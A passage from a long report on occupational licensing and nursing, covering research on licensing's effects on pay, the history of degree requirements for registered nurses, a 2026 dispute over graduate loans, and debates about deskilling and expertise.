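The versions also differ on nurses who were not white. In the draft, their share of registered nurses rose from 3.6 to 12.9 percent between 1950 and 1980 in states that licensed early, and from 4.8 to 9.6 percent in states that licensed late. This seemed to support the idea that a licence helps people whom employers would otherwise underrate. The result weakened when Law and Marks added more controls, and in the published paper the estimated effect on minority participation was negative and not statistically significant. The published paper still found that minority nurses' wages rose faster than other nurses' wages.

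The 2017 estimates deserve the most weight, but they depend on uncertain licensing dates. If Massachusetts hospitals had to hire licensed nurses from 1958, treating the state as unlicensed makes the effect of licensing look smaller than it was. The method also cannot separate the effects of a new law from those of other changes in the same state at about the same time. States that licensed registered nurses early already had more of them in 1950, although those nurses did not earn more.

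The number of nurses did not fall, as capture theory predicts, or rise, as public-interest theory predicts, so neither of the main theories of licensing fits the result neatly. Law and Marks say the two effects may have cancelled each other out, or that neither theory may be right.

### Do licences raise pay in other occupations?

The sociologist Redbird made a much broader comparison in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, covering more than 4.5 million workers in 500 occupations over 30 years. She compared workers in states that licensed their occupation with workers in the same occupation elsewhere, and followed wages after each law passed. Licensing changed typical weekly pay by between −0.19 and −1.23 percent, with no lasting gain even after twenty years. The number of workers rose by more than 7 percent, the proportion of women by about 2 percent, and the proportion of Black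 workers by more than 3 percent.

Redbird's explanation is that unlicensed occupations also have barriers, but informal ones. Someone without contacts may never learn how to get a first job. A licensing law creates a published list of steps, and schools and advisers soon appear to help people through them. The licence then gives an employer a reason to hire a stranger. Redbird also warns that women in licensed occupations tend to cluster at the bottom of the pay range.

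Kleiner and his co-authors have mostly found the opposite. Han and Kleiner (2018), in *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering*, studied 13 occupations that every state had licensed by 2015, using records going back to 1940. The longer a state had required the licence, the more people in the occupation earned. Grandfathered workers, who were exempt from the new requirements, also earned more as the years passed, so extra training cannot explain their gain. Fewer people moved into or out of these occupations, but the evidence that the occupations shrank was weak.

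Han and Kleiner attribute part of the growing premium to ratcheting. Once an occupation is licensed, its association can ask for stricter entry rules, which only newcomers have to meet. The requirement for accountants rose from four years of university to five, and the requirement for physical therapists rose from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate.

The choice of occupations probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Many of Redbird's 500 occupations have recent or easily obtained licences, and a short course and a fee are unlikely to keep many people out. Han and Kleiner's 13 all won a licence in every state, so they may also have been unusually good at getting stricter rules afterwards. Nursing seems to fall between the two groups, with some gain in pay but no clear reduction in the number of nurses.

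### Why medicine became scarce and nursing did not

Doctors followed the strictest version of this path. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a survey of American medical schools that condemned most of them. The American Medical Association used it to press for tougher admissions, longer courses and fewer places. Many schools closed or merged, while doctors already in practice kept their licences. According to Han and Kleiner, Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets found more than twenty years later that doctors had raised their pay by 17 percent more than dentists, who had not changed their requirements much. Doctors' longer training may account for some of that difference.

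This seems to conflict with Law and Kim's finding that doctors earned no more in states with stricter rules. But a school that closed in one state had also supplied doctors to others, so the shortage could raise incomes in strict and lenient states alike. Comparing states would then not show the increase.

The number of people who qualify for a licence depends on how many training places there are, and on who gains from adding more. Most doctors worked for themselves and benefited from having fewer competitors, and no large employer was paying to train more of them. Nurses worked for hospitals, which wanted more graduates and lobbied Congress to pay for their training. A state board could refuse to approve a bad nursing school, but it had little power to limit the number of nurses.

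When registered nurses were scarce, hospitals could also give some of the nurses' tasks to practical nurses and aides, who were paid less. No comparable group could substitute for doctors until nurse practitioners began to take on some diagnosis and treatment in the 1970s.

Between 1950 and 1970, while about forty states made the licence compulsory, the number of professional nurses more than doubled. Demand for hospital care was growing quickly, and nursing schools were able to expand to meet it. To make registered nurses scarce, their associations would have had to control the schools as well as the title.

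## Degree requirements and who gets to set them

In 1965, the American Nurses Association proposed that every new professional nurse should have a university degree. No state today requires a bachelor's degree before a nurse starts work, but most registered nurses have one, largely because hospitals came to prefer nurses who do.

### Three routes to one licence

An American can become a registered nurse by earning a hospital diploma, a two-year associate degree or a four-year bachelor's degree. Associate degrees usually come from community colleges, which offer short, fairly cheap courses close to home. In *Reframing Disorder*, Matthias (2011) traces the diploma to Bellevue Hospital in New York in 1873, the associate degree to Orange County Community College in New York State in 1952 and the bachelor's degree to the University of Cincinnati in 1916. Graduates of all three routes take the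 same licensing examination and use the same title.

The associate degree overtook the diploma within a few decades. The shares below show how registered nurses first trained and come from Nelson's *Education for Professional Nursing Practice*. The associate degree's 1965 share is the remainder after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Route | Usual length | 1965 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital diploma | 2 to 3 years | 78% | 30% |
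| Associate degree | 2 years, often longer in practice | about 7% | 40% |
| Bachelor's degree | 4 years | about 15% | 29% |

The diploma has since almost disappeared. Only 3.1 percent of nurses who graduated between 2005 and 2008 held one, according to the National Academies.

### Montag's technical nurse

Mildred Montag designed the associate degree for a new kind of nurse, a technician who would rank between the practical nurse and the professional nurse. She had founded a nursing school at Adelphi College on Long Island during the Second World War, and then wrote her doctoral dissertation, *Education for Nursing Technicians*, at Teachers College, Columbia University.

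Mahaffey's *The Relevance of Associate Degree Nursing Education* describes the trial that Montag directed from January 1952. Seven schools took part, and an anonymous group of women paid for it. Students spent about half their course on general subjects and half on nursing, and practised in nursing homes, clinics and public schools as well as hospitals. The colleges attracted men and older, married women. Hospital schools had refused older or married students.

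Montag reported that the graduates passed the licensing examination and could do the work of a staff nurse, which made it hard to treat them as a separate grade. States licensed them as registered nurses, and employers had little reason to give them different jobs. At times in the 1960s a new programme opened every week, and within 25 years there were nearly 700. Marilyn Klainberg, a professor at Adelphi, says in *Mildred Montag envisions AD nursing education* that Montag never meant the two-year course to replace the bachelor's degree. But the technical nurse had no separate licence or title, and college teachers came to resent the word "technical".

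### The proposal of 1965

In December 1965 the American Nurses Association published a position paper by a committee of thirteen. Donley and Flaherty's *Revisiting the American Nurses Association's First Position on Education for Nurses* quotes its main recommendations. The committee recommended a minimum of a bachelor's degree for "beginning professional nursing practice" and an associate degree for "beginning technical nursing practice." It also recommended that associate degree courses replace practical nursing courses and that assistants train in vocational schools. Under this plan, hospitals would have to give up their nursing schools.

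Smith, in *A Policy Perspective on the Entry into Practice Issue*, adds a demand for a new licence, "Registered Associate Nurse", for nurses with associate degrees. This would have given Montag's technician the legal status she lacked, but it would also have prevented future community college graduates from becoming registered nurses.

The committee argued that science and new treatments had made nursing more complex, and that hospital schools mostly prepared students to care for acutely ill inpatients. It also argued that more young women could now go to college, so nursing would lose able recruits unless it offered them a degree. It wanted taxpayers to pay for nurses' education, instead of the patients of hospitals that ran schools.

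Donley and Flaherty see the paper mainly as an attempt to gain independence. Hospitals still decided what most students learned, and the association hoped to do for nursing what the Flexner report had done for medicine. Status also mattered, since nurses had less formal education than the other health professionals they worked with.

Hospitals had good reasons to object to the proposal. In 1963 about three quarters of the country's 125,000 nursing students were in diploma programmes, and most diploma students worked 24 to 30 hours a week on the wards. Diploma graduates knew the hospital's routines, while new graduates with bachelor's degrees were often shocked by hospital work. The proposal also came out in the year Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, which was about to fill more hospital beds.

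### The four states chosen to go first

The association later resolved that the bachelor's degree should become the minimum by 1985. It chose Oregon, Montana, Maine and North Dakota to go first and sent them money, expecting little resistance. Smith reconstructed the attempt mostly from state archives because three of the four nursing boards had kept almost no records of it.

In Oregon the nursing board could change the requirement on its own. In March 1982 it voted to require a bachelor's degree for registered nurses and an associate degree for practical nurses. The community colleges, whose graduates would no longer qualify as registered nurses, appealed to the legislature. They argued that nobody had shown a need for the change, that it would raise costs and leave rural areas short of nurses, and that it would shut out their typical students. A group called Concerned Nurses of Oregon cited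 a 1981 national survey in which 80 percent of registered nurses opposed the change. In April 1985 the legislature passed a bill that took away the board's power to set educational requirements.

Montana's board assumed it had the same power, but the state's attorney general decided in August 1985 that it did not. Supporters therefore had to ask the legislature. Hospitals expected trouble recruiting graduates to rural areas, and some nurses called the plan unfair to people who could not afford four years of study. Legislators defeated the bill in January 1987, less than three weeks after its introduction.

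Maine's board knew that only the legislature could act. Legislators approved the change in principle in 1986, but postponed it until a commission had studied its effects on costs, the supply of nurses and nurses already working. The commission recommended against a further bill in 1993, and the bill died. Smith also gives 2003 as the year opponents had the standard rescinded, but the account of the bills fits 1993 better.

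Only North Dakota put the requirement into effect. Its legislature had given the nursing board authority over education in 1977, and the board adopted the new rules in November 1985. Two hospitals with diploma schools sued, arguing that the legislature could not constitutionally give the board that power. They lost in August 1986, and the requirement took effect within months.

According to Nelson, 54 percent of North Dakota's nurses held at least a bachelor's degree by 1997, even though the state was rural and many students were working parents with little money. The national share was about 47 percent, according to a 2006 federal report that Donley and Flaherty cite in a later version of their article. A compulsory degree was therefore workable in a state where critics would have expected it to fail.

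Hospitals and nursing homes backed bills to repeal the degree requirement in most legislative sessions between 1987 and 2001. They blamed it for the state's shortage of nurses and pointed out that no other state had such a rule. The shortage is weak evidence against the requirement, since states without it were short of nurses too. In 2003 the state nurses' association tried to end the argument with a bill to move the approval of nursing schools from the nursing board to the board of higher education. Nurses disagreed about the bill, and legislators replaced it with one that restored the old routes into nursing.

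Smith blames the defeats partly on supporters' failure to build lasting alliances with hospitals, nursing homes and two-year colleges, which were all better at lobbying. Smith also blames divisions among nurses, most of whom had no bachelor's degree, though the campaign's leaders usually did. An opponent told Maine legislators that North Dakota's rule came from "nine persons, the Board of Nursing of North Dakota".

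Nelson reports a simpler pattern, which George and Young found in 1990 when they compared proposals across the country. Action was unlikely in states that had at least twice as many associate degree programmes as bachelor's programmes. By the time the association tried to set a national minimum, hundreds of colleges depended on a lower requirement. If short courses in directing coding agents spread before anyone agrees on a standard, their providers will probably resist a higher standard in the same way.

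### How employers raised the requirement

Hospitals that opposed a compulsory degree later asked for one when hiring. A hiring preference suits an employer better than a law because the employer can drop it when staff are scarce, and it does not bind nearby nursing homes or rural hospitals.

In surveys in the early 2020s, nursing schools reported that about a quarter of hospitals and other employers required new nurses to have a bachelor's degree and that about 70 percent strongly preferred it. The schools offered bachelor's degrees, so they may have seen more of the employers that wanted one.

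Some of the pressure came from "Magnet" status, a voluntary award that the American Nurses Association's credentialing arm gives to hospitals it judges to have excellent nursing. Hospitals use the award to attract staff and patients. Since 2013 the credentialing arm has expected nurse managers in these hospitals to hold a degree in nursing. It also asked applicants for a plan to have 80 percent of their nurses hold bachelor's degrees. Through the award, the association persuaded hospitals to adopt part of what it had failed to get legislatures to require.

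In 2010 the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the government on health, recommended raising the share of nurses with bachelor's degrees from about half to 80 percent by 2020. The country missed the target, but in a 2022 national survey by the state nursing boards, about 72 percent of registered nurses held a bachelor's or higher degree.

Many nurses with a bachelor's degree earned it after qualifying. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN), which represents bachelor's and graduate programmes, counted 88,960 licensed nurses studying for a bachelor's degree in autumn 2023, about a quarter of all students on bachelor's courses in nursing. In a study from the late 1980s, licensed nurses on these courses most often gave career mobility as their reason for enrolling, and only 29 percent expected a high salary.

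AACN still calls the bachelor's degree the minimum for professional practice, but says it will not try to stop associate degree graduates from becoming registered nurses. Most of its members support licensing them, though with a different scope of practice. The National League for Nursing, whose members include teachers from all kinds of programmes, opposed a draft AACN recommendation that every nurse should attain a bachelor's degree. In Community College Daily's *NLN backs associate degree for entry-level nursing jobs*, the League argues that more than half of new nurses start with an associate degree and that many four-year programmes lack room for qualified applicants. Community colleges also train more minority students and more students from rural areas without a university.

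### New York's ten-year law

In December 2017, New York's governor signed a compromise into law. New nurses may still qualify with a diploma or an associate degree, but they must earn a bachelor's degree in nursing within ten years of getting their licence. The law exempts nurses already licensed and students already in training.

This "BSN in 10" rule, named after the Bachelor of Science in Nursing, addresses several objections from the 1980s. Community colleges keep their students, hospitals can hire new nurses just as quickly, and nurses can earn a wage while they study. The burden falls on future nurses, who have no vote yet. No nurse has reached the ten-year limit, so New York has not had to decide whether to bar experienced nurses without the degree from working during a shortage.

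### Do nurses with degrees save lives?

Oregon's community colleges were right in 1985 that there was little evidence for the change. The best-known study came out in 2003, the year North Dakota gave up its requirement. Linda Aiken and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania examined the records of about 232,000 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals and surveyed the nurses there. The share of nurses with at least a bachelor's degree ranged from zero to 77 percent by hospital.

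After adjusting for how ill the patients were, and for the hospital's size, technology, teaching role and staffing, they found that each additional 10 percentage points of nurses with degrees went with 5 percent lower odds of death within 30 days. The odds fall by the same proportion at each step. A hospital with 60 percent of its nurses holding degrees is four steps above one with 20 percent, so its patients' odds of dying would be

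0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

times as high, or about 19 percent lower. In 2014 Aiken and other researchers reported a similar result, 7 percent lower odds for each 10 points, from 300 hospitals in nine European countries.

Critics object that better hospitals may hire more graduates. A well-run hospital with good surgeons can attract nurses with degrees, and its patients may survive because of the surgeons. Aiken and her colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but good management is hard to measure.

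Two later studies tried to avoid this problem. Kutney-Lee and colleagues followed Pennsylvania hospitals from 1999 to 2006 and found that deaths fell more where the share of nurses with degrees had risen more. This rules out lasting differences between hospitals as the explanation, but a hospital that hires more graduates may also be improving in other ways. Yakusheva and colleagues compared patients within one hospital and found that those who received more of their care from nurses with bachelor's degrees were less likely to die. But the study covered only one hospital, and its managers may not have assigned nurses to patients at random.

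The evidence is fairly consistent that patients do better when more of their nurses have bachelor's degrees, but it is less clear that the degree is the cause. More able or determined students may be more likely to finish a degree, and they might have been better nurses even without it. In that case a hospital would still gain by hiring graduates, but a state would gain much less by requiring every nurse to have a degree.

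### Britain and American accountants

Other countries found it easier to require a degree. Australia and New Zealand moved all nurse education to bachelor's level in the 1990s. In England, every new nursing course has led to a degree since 2013. The government pays for most healthcare in the United Kingdom, and one regulator sets the standard for nurses across the country, with no state legislatures that could take that power away.

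England still wanted a cheaper grade of nurse. Britain had stopped training its earlier second grade, the enrolled nurse, in the 1990s. In 2017 the English health service began training nursing associates, who usually study for two years while working and rank between healthcare assistants and registered nurses. The regulator opened its register to them in 2019. They resemble Montag's technicians, but they have their own title and their own part of the register. Nursing unions feared that hospitals would use them in place of registered nurses, much as American nurses had once feared that practical nurses would replace them.

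American accountants raised their degree requirement and later partly reversed the increase. Certified public accountants, who may sign company audits, once needed a four-year degree of about 120 credit hours. Florida began requiring 150 hours, in effect a fifth year, in 1983, and almost every other state followed. The economist John Barrios compared states that made the change at different times. He found that the rule reduced the number of first-time exam candidates by about 15 percent, and he found no sign that the accountants who qualified under it did better work.

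Accounting firms later struggled to recruit. In January 2025 Ohio passed a law that lets candidates qualify with a bachelor's degree, two years' experience and the usual exam, and more than a dozen other states passed similar laws that year. Accounting's national associations rewrote their model law to allow the same route. Accountants changed their own rule after it left their firms short of recruits, whereas in North Dakota employers had forced a repeal on the nursing board.

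### The 2026 dispute over "professional" degrees

In 2026 nurses had to argue in court that their graduate degrees were professional degrees. The dispute concerns federal loans for postgraduate study, so it affects nurses who want to become nurse practitioners, anaesthetists or teachers, but not how people first become nurses.

Graduate students used to be able to borrow the full cost of a degree from the government. A law that President Trump signed in July 2025 limits most of them to $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total, but allows "professional students" $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. The Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Student Loan Provisions of the Working Families Tax Cuts* (2026) explains how the department decided who counts as professional. The department listed eleven fields, including medicine, law, pharmacy, chiropractic and theology. A degree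 in any other field had to meet several criteria, including that it generally be a doctorate, lead to a licensed occupation and belong to the same official subject group as a listed field.

The department left nursing off the list. It said the definition was only for administering loans and was not a judgement of any occupation's importance. But the department's criteria also required professionals to work "free from another professional's supervision", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Judge blocks Trump plan that would limit graduate student loans in nursing* (2026). Nurses had been trying to work without doctors' supervision since before 1965. The loan limit also mattered because some courses for nurse anaesthetists cost more than $100,000.

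Nursing associations, other professional groups and a coalition of states sued. The states' complaint (California Attorney General, 2026) quotes the older definition that Congress had adopted, which gave examples of professional degrees but said they were "not limited to" those fields. On 24 June Judge Beryl Howell in Washington blocked the department's narrower version. She reasoned that Congress, by adopting a definition already in force, had "removed any discretionary authority" to narrow it (quoted in Higher Ed Dive).

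The order was a stay, which suspends part of the rule while the case continues, though many people called it an injunction. The limits on borrowing took effect on 1 July as planned. ABC News' *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling* (2026) reports that the department issued a temporary list of 29 professional degrees, including the master's degree in nursing and two nursing doctorates. Some theology degrees are no longer included.

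The temporary list leaves out research doctorates in nursing. OADN's *Federal Graduate Loan Limits Update* (2026), from the association for associate degree nursing, reports that the plaintiffs amended their complaint in August to challenge this. The American Nurses Association's separate lawsuit in Massachusetts was still pending then. The Senate rejected an attempt to overturn the whole rule on the day of Howell's decision. Members of Congress from both parties have sponsored a bill that would permanently add graduate nursing degrees to the definition.

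NASFAA, the association of college financial aid administrators, warns in *Temporary Changes to Professional Student Loan Limits* that students who borrow at the higher limit might have to return money if the department wins. A student who borrows $50,000 for the year would receive $25,000 in the first term, already more than the lower limit for the whole year.

The department is still defending its original definition. According to NASFAA's *Financial Aid Litigation*, updated on 24 November, written arguments in the main case close on 18 December 2026, and the judge could rule at any time after that. The hearing in the states' case is on the same day. A third case, brought by labour unions, runs until at least 8 January 2027.

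## Deskilling: what the claim is and how it has been tested

The American Nurses Association called for nurses to have degrees in 1965, partly because it thought nursing had become more complex. But over the previous twenty years, hospitals had handed much of the registered nurse's daily work to practical nurses and aides, some with only a few weeks' training. It isn't obvious whether a job that changes this way requires more skill or less. Sociologists and economists have argued over the same question about factory workers, clerks and taxi drivers.

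### Jobs, people and beginners

A job is deskilled when reorganising or automating the work lowers the skill it requires, so an employer can fill it with someone less trained. The people who did the job before may be as able as ever. For example, a shoemaker who goes to work on an assembly line still knows how to make a shoe.

Skill loss happens when a person gets worse at something through lack of practice. A nurse who returns to a ward after ten years in management will probably be clumsy at finding a vein, although the job still requires that skill.

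In never-skilling, beginners fail to acquire a skill because a tool does the work they would have learned from. A nursing student who has only used electronic monitors may never learn to judge a pulse by touch. Her older colleagues still know how, so the hospital may not notice the gap until they retire. Researchers have begun to run trials that test for this effect in programmers who learn with an AI assistant.

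The long academic argument over deskilling is about jobs, and researchers test for it by comparing what a job required at two dates. They test for skill loss by giving the same people the same test twice, and for never-skilling by checking whether beginners who learned with the tool do worse without it than beginners who never had it.

### Braverman's argument

The deskilling argument began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, a Marxist, had worked as a coppersmith before going into publishing. He started from the fact that an employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work. The employer still has to get the work done, which is hard while the worker understands the job better than the manager and can set her own pace.

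Managers therefore try to separate planning from doing. Braverman's main example was the engineer Frederick Taylor, who told managers to study how workers did a job, write down the best method and make everyone follow it. By Taylor's account, he got a labourer at Bethlehem Steel to load 47 tons of iron a day instead of 12½ by having a supervisor tell the man when to lift and rest. The man's pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day.

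Once managers control the plan, they can split the job into simple parts. This saves money even if nobody works any faster, as the mathematician Charles Babbage had pointed out in the nineteenth century. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a craftsman at $30 an hour and eight need only a labourer at $12. If the craftsman does everything, the job costs $300. If he does only the hard part, it costs

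2 × 30 + 8 × 12 = $156.

The employer also gains control, because a labourer who does one simple task is easy to replace and has little bargaining power. Braverman concluded that competition would push employers to divide work in this way throughout the economy. *Defending Marx and Braverman* stresses that he expected office work to follow the same course as factory work. The sociologist Philip Kraft soon applied the argument to programmers.

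### What the critics said

Many critics replied that old trades may lose skill while new ones appear that need more of it. The car ruined the wheelwright's trade but created work for mechanics. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) argues that this criticism misreads Braverman, who thought it too simple to claim that work steadily loses skill and described how capitalism kept creating new kinds of work. That defence makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because if skilled jobs keep appearing and then losing their skill, the average skill level could rise or fall.

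A related objection is that Braverman measured the decline in skill by comparing workers with craftsmen, but most workers in the past weren't craftsmen. A farm labourer's daughter who became a typist had probably not moved into less skilled work.

Braverman also said little about how workers respond. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who had worked as a machine operator in an American engine factory, found that operators treated their output targets as a game, which kept them working hard without close supervision (his 1979 critique is cited in Anderson, Ling and Brophy's introduction to a fifty-year retrospective on Braverman's book). Other workers fought back through unions. Nurses had licensing laws, which barred hospitals from giving some tasks to aides, however much money that would have saved.

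Finally, managers want profit, and controlling workers is only one way to get it. Dividing a job among several workers requires supervisors, and mistakes happen when one worker hands over to another, so an employer may do better with a skilled worker who can make decisions on the spot.

### Team nursing and primary nursing

During the Second World War, many hospitals divided ward work by task, much as Taylor had divided factory work. One nurse gave every patient's medicines, another changed all the dressings, and an aide took the temperatures. This system, called functional nursing, let hospitals run wards with few trained staff, but nobody knew any one patient well.

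In the early 1950s Eleanor Lambertsen, a nurse educator at Teachers College in New York, developed team nursing as a remedy. A registered nurse led a small team of practical nurses and aides who shared a group of patients. At the start of the shift the nurse assigned patients to team members based on how ill the patients were and what each team member could do. She gave the treatments that required her licence and checked the others' work. She was also supposed to hold a daily conference at which the team planned each patient's care.

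Much of this fits Braverman's argument. The registered nurse planned the care, lower-paid staff carried it out, and the hospital saved money. But the planner was herself a nurse, so her job came to include supervision and more of the difficult treatments, while the simple work went to people who did little else. On busy wards the conferences often lapsed, and team leaders complained that medicines and paperwork kept them away from patients.

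Primary nursing reversed this division. Marie Manthey and her colleagues introduced it at the University of Minnesota's hospitals in the late 1960s. One registered nurse took responsibility for a few patients from admission to discharge. She planned their care and, when she was on duty, gave most of it herself, including baths and meals. Other nurses followed her plan when she was off. Its supporters argued that a trained nurse washing a patient can notice, for example, that his breathing has changed or his skin is breaking down.

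Braverman's argument gives no reason to expect an employer to recombine planning and doing, but Babbage's arithmetic helps explain why one might. If the craftsman in the earlier example earned $15 an hour instead of $30, he would cost $150 for the whole job, against $126 for the split version, and poor coordination could easily wipe out the $24 saving. Registered nurses were fairly cheap in these years compared with practical nurses and aides, partly because large hospitals could hold their wages down (monopsony). In the 1990s, when insurers were squeezing hospitals' income, many hospitals went back to using more aides. Costs seem to explain these changes better than a constant drive for control does.

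Over the same decades, nurses took on work that doctors had kept for themselves, including measuring blood pressure, drawing blood, starting intravenous drips and giving transfusions. From 1962, hospitals opened coronary care units for heart attack patients. Nurses there learned to read the heart monitor and to give the electric shock themselves instead of waiting for a doctor, because a patient whose heart loses its rhythm can die within minutes. In 1965 Loretta Ford, a nurse, and Henry Silver, a doctor, began training nurse practitioners at the University of Colorado to examine children and treat minor illnesses.

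Registered nurses lost practice in bathing and feeding patients and keeping them comfortable. They also lost some skills that private duty had demanded, such as cooking for the sick and running a sickroom alone. They gained skills in reading monitors, handling powerful drugs, spotting emergencies and directing other staff. The registered nurse's own job probably became more skilled, even as hospitals created many low-skilled jobs beside it. This judgement is based mostly on descriptions by nurses and managers, who disagreed about whether giving a bath was skilled work.

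### Expertise as a barrier to entry

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) proposed a way to put very different tasks on one scale. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that each worker must do in full. For example, most professionals file their own travel receipts, which needs no training but is hard to delegate because only the traveller knows what the money was for.

In their model, each worker has a level of expertise e between 0 and 1, and each skilled task has a difficulty t on the same scale. A worker can do a task only if e is at least as large as t. Every occupation also contains generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and machines never take over. Machines can do every skilled task up to a level I, which rises as technology improves. If an occupation's hardest task has difficulty h, a worker can enter it when

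e ≥ h, or when I ≥ h.

In an occupation whose hardest task has difficulty 0.6, machines do the easier half of the skilled work when I reaches 0.3. Newcomers still need expertise of 0.6, because people still do the tasks between 0.3 and 0.6. Workers now spend their time on those tasks and the generic ones, so they produce more and earn more. When I reaches 0.6, machines do all the skilled tasks. Anyone can then do the job, so new workers enter and pay falls to the level of unskilled work.

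The same technological advance therefore raises pay in occupations that still have skilled tasks and lowers it in an occupation that has just lost its last one. Unlike Braverman's account, this model does not depend on managers wanting control over workers.

In practice, automation doesn't always start with the easiest tasks, so Autor and Thompson test a looser prediction. If a job loses its easier tasks, the average expertise of the remaining tasks rises, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it loses its harder tasks, more people qualify and they earn less. In this prediction, pay and employment move in opposite directions, whereas the usual view is that automation lowers both by reducing the demand for workers.

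### Scoring tasks by their words

Autor and Thompson score a task by how specialised the words in its description are. Experts coin terms for things they discuss often and other people rarely do. An economist says "elasticity" where a layman would need a whole phrase.

They start with an educational guide to word frequencies based on 60,000 samples of school and college texts. The guide gives each word an index,

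10 × (log₁₀ U + 4),

where U is the word's frequency, adjusted for how widely it appears across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. The adjustment keeps words like "pernicious" from counting as highly technical, since they are rare but turn up in every field.

Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100 so that a higher score means more expertise. They also correct for words such as "mop", which are rare in print but hardly technical, using a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. They average the word scores for each task and then the task scores for each occupation. The scale sets the average occupation in 1980 at zero and measures distance from it in standard deviations. On this scale, a housekeeper's task of making beds scores −10.93, and an air traffic controller's task of monitoring aircraft on the ground scores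 4.15.

The scores account for 32 percent of the variation in pay between occupations in 1980 and 49 percent in 2018. They also predict pay among occupations whose workers have similar education.

The scores are wrong where the wording is misleading. Operating punch-card machines scores 11.31, higher than the air traffic controllers' task, probably because the words are obsolete. Managers' scores are too low because descriptions of their work are full of vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Dental assistants score well above computer scientists but earn less than half as much.

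### Comparing 1977 with 2018

The task descriptions come from two US government catalogues, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* of 1977 and the O*NET database of 2018, which rarely use the same words for the same task. Autor and Thompson therefore used an AI language model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. They counted two tasks as the same if their numbers were close enough, and set the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They classified unmatched 1977 tasks as having disappeared and unmatched 2018 tasks as new.

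File clerks show how this works. In 1977 their average score was 0.22. About 13 percent of their tasks later disappeared, including punching data onto cards, and these scored −1.55 on average. Losing them raised the average by

0.132 × (0.22 − (−1.55)) ≈ 0.23.

About 5 percent of the clerks' tasks in 2018 were new, such as typing file numbers into a computer. These scored −4.79, against an average of 0.51 for all their tasks that year, and so lowered the average by

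0.053 × (0.51 − (−4.79)) ≈ 0.28.

The net fall was about 0.05. File clerks swapped one kind of data entry for another, and the job needed about as much expertise as before.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson's main example compares two clerical jobs that computers changed at the same time. The pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
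|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Stock clerks earned more than bookkeepers in 1980, but by 2018 bookkeepers earned 46 percent more than stock clerks. Software took over the bookkeepers' simpler work, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them the problems that needed judgement. Bookkeepers' pay rose by 39 percent while their number fell by 32 percent. For stock clerks, computers and scanners took over the harder work of tracking stock and working out prices, leaving counting and shelving, which far more people could do. The number of stock clerks rose by 175 percent and their pay fell by 13 percent.

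Online shopping created a great deal of warehouse work, which could also account for the extra stock clerks. But higher demand alone should have raised their pay, so the fall in pay supports the expertise explanation. The bookkeepers' case is less clear, because companies may have needed fewer of them once each could do more, and those who kept their jobs may have been the best paid to begin with. Autor and Thompson accept that demand for bookkeeping may have reached a limit, although their model assumes that it doesn't.

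Automation can also lower the skill a job requires and later raise it. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson suggest that Amazon's robots may take over the physical work that its earlier software left to people. There would then be fewer warehouse jobs, but they would be more technical and better paid.

### Results across 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then tested the prediction on 303 occupations covering American civilian workers, using pay and employment in 1980 and 2018. For each occupation they estimated

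change in pay = a + b × (change in expertise) + c × (change in number of tasks) + group effect + error,

where the group effect allows for trends shared by broad groups such as clerical or transport jobs. They ran the same estimate for employment. The results below are changes per decade compared with other occupations.

| | Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | Number of tasks rises by 10 percent |
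|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | up 1.8% | up 3.3% |
| Employment | down 5.1% | up 14% |

When an occupation gains tasks, employers need more workers, so pay and employment rise together. When its tasks demand more expertise, fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. The estimates of all four effects are statistically significant. But changes in expertise account for only about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth that remains after allowing for the occupational groups. The model describes a real pattern but poorly predicts what will happen to any single occupation.

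These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. As a stricter test, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, meaning those that follow set rules. Computers were especially good at these, and about two thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine. Expertise would have risen by about 2 standard deviations for accounting clerks and fallen by about 2 for payroll clerks. The calculation uses only the tasks of 1977, so later changes in an occupation can't affect it.

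Pay rose more in occupations that stood to gain expertise, as the model predicts. The employment result was weaker. There was no measurable effect across all 300 occupations in this test, and a clear negative effect appeared only without four occupations that had nearly collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe operators. There was a reason to leave these out, since the model assumes that every job keeps some tasks machines can't do. But the theory is incomplete because it doesn't cover the jobs that automation hit hardest.

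The scores also bear on Braverman's broader claim. Between 1980 and 2018 the average expertise that jobs required rose by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. It rose in ten of twelve broad groups and fell in the other two (farming and mining; cleaning and protective services). This is evidence against a general loss of skill after 1980, but it doesn't show much gain either. The comparison doesn't cover the factory and office work of the decades before 1974, which Braverman was writing about. It also measures changes within existing occupations, so it leaves out the new skilled trades his critics had in mind.

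### Taxi drivers

Taxi drivers once needed to know a city's streets by heart, but satellite navigation made that knowledge much less valuable. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that wages fell as a result, but there were many more drivers.

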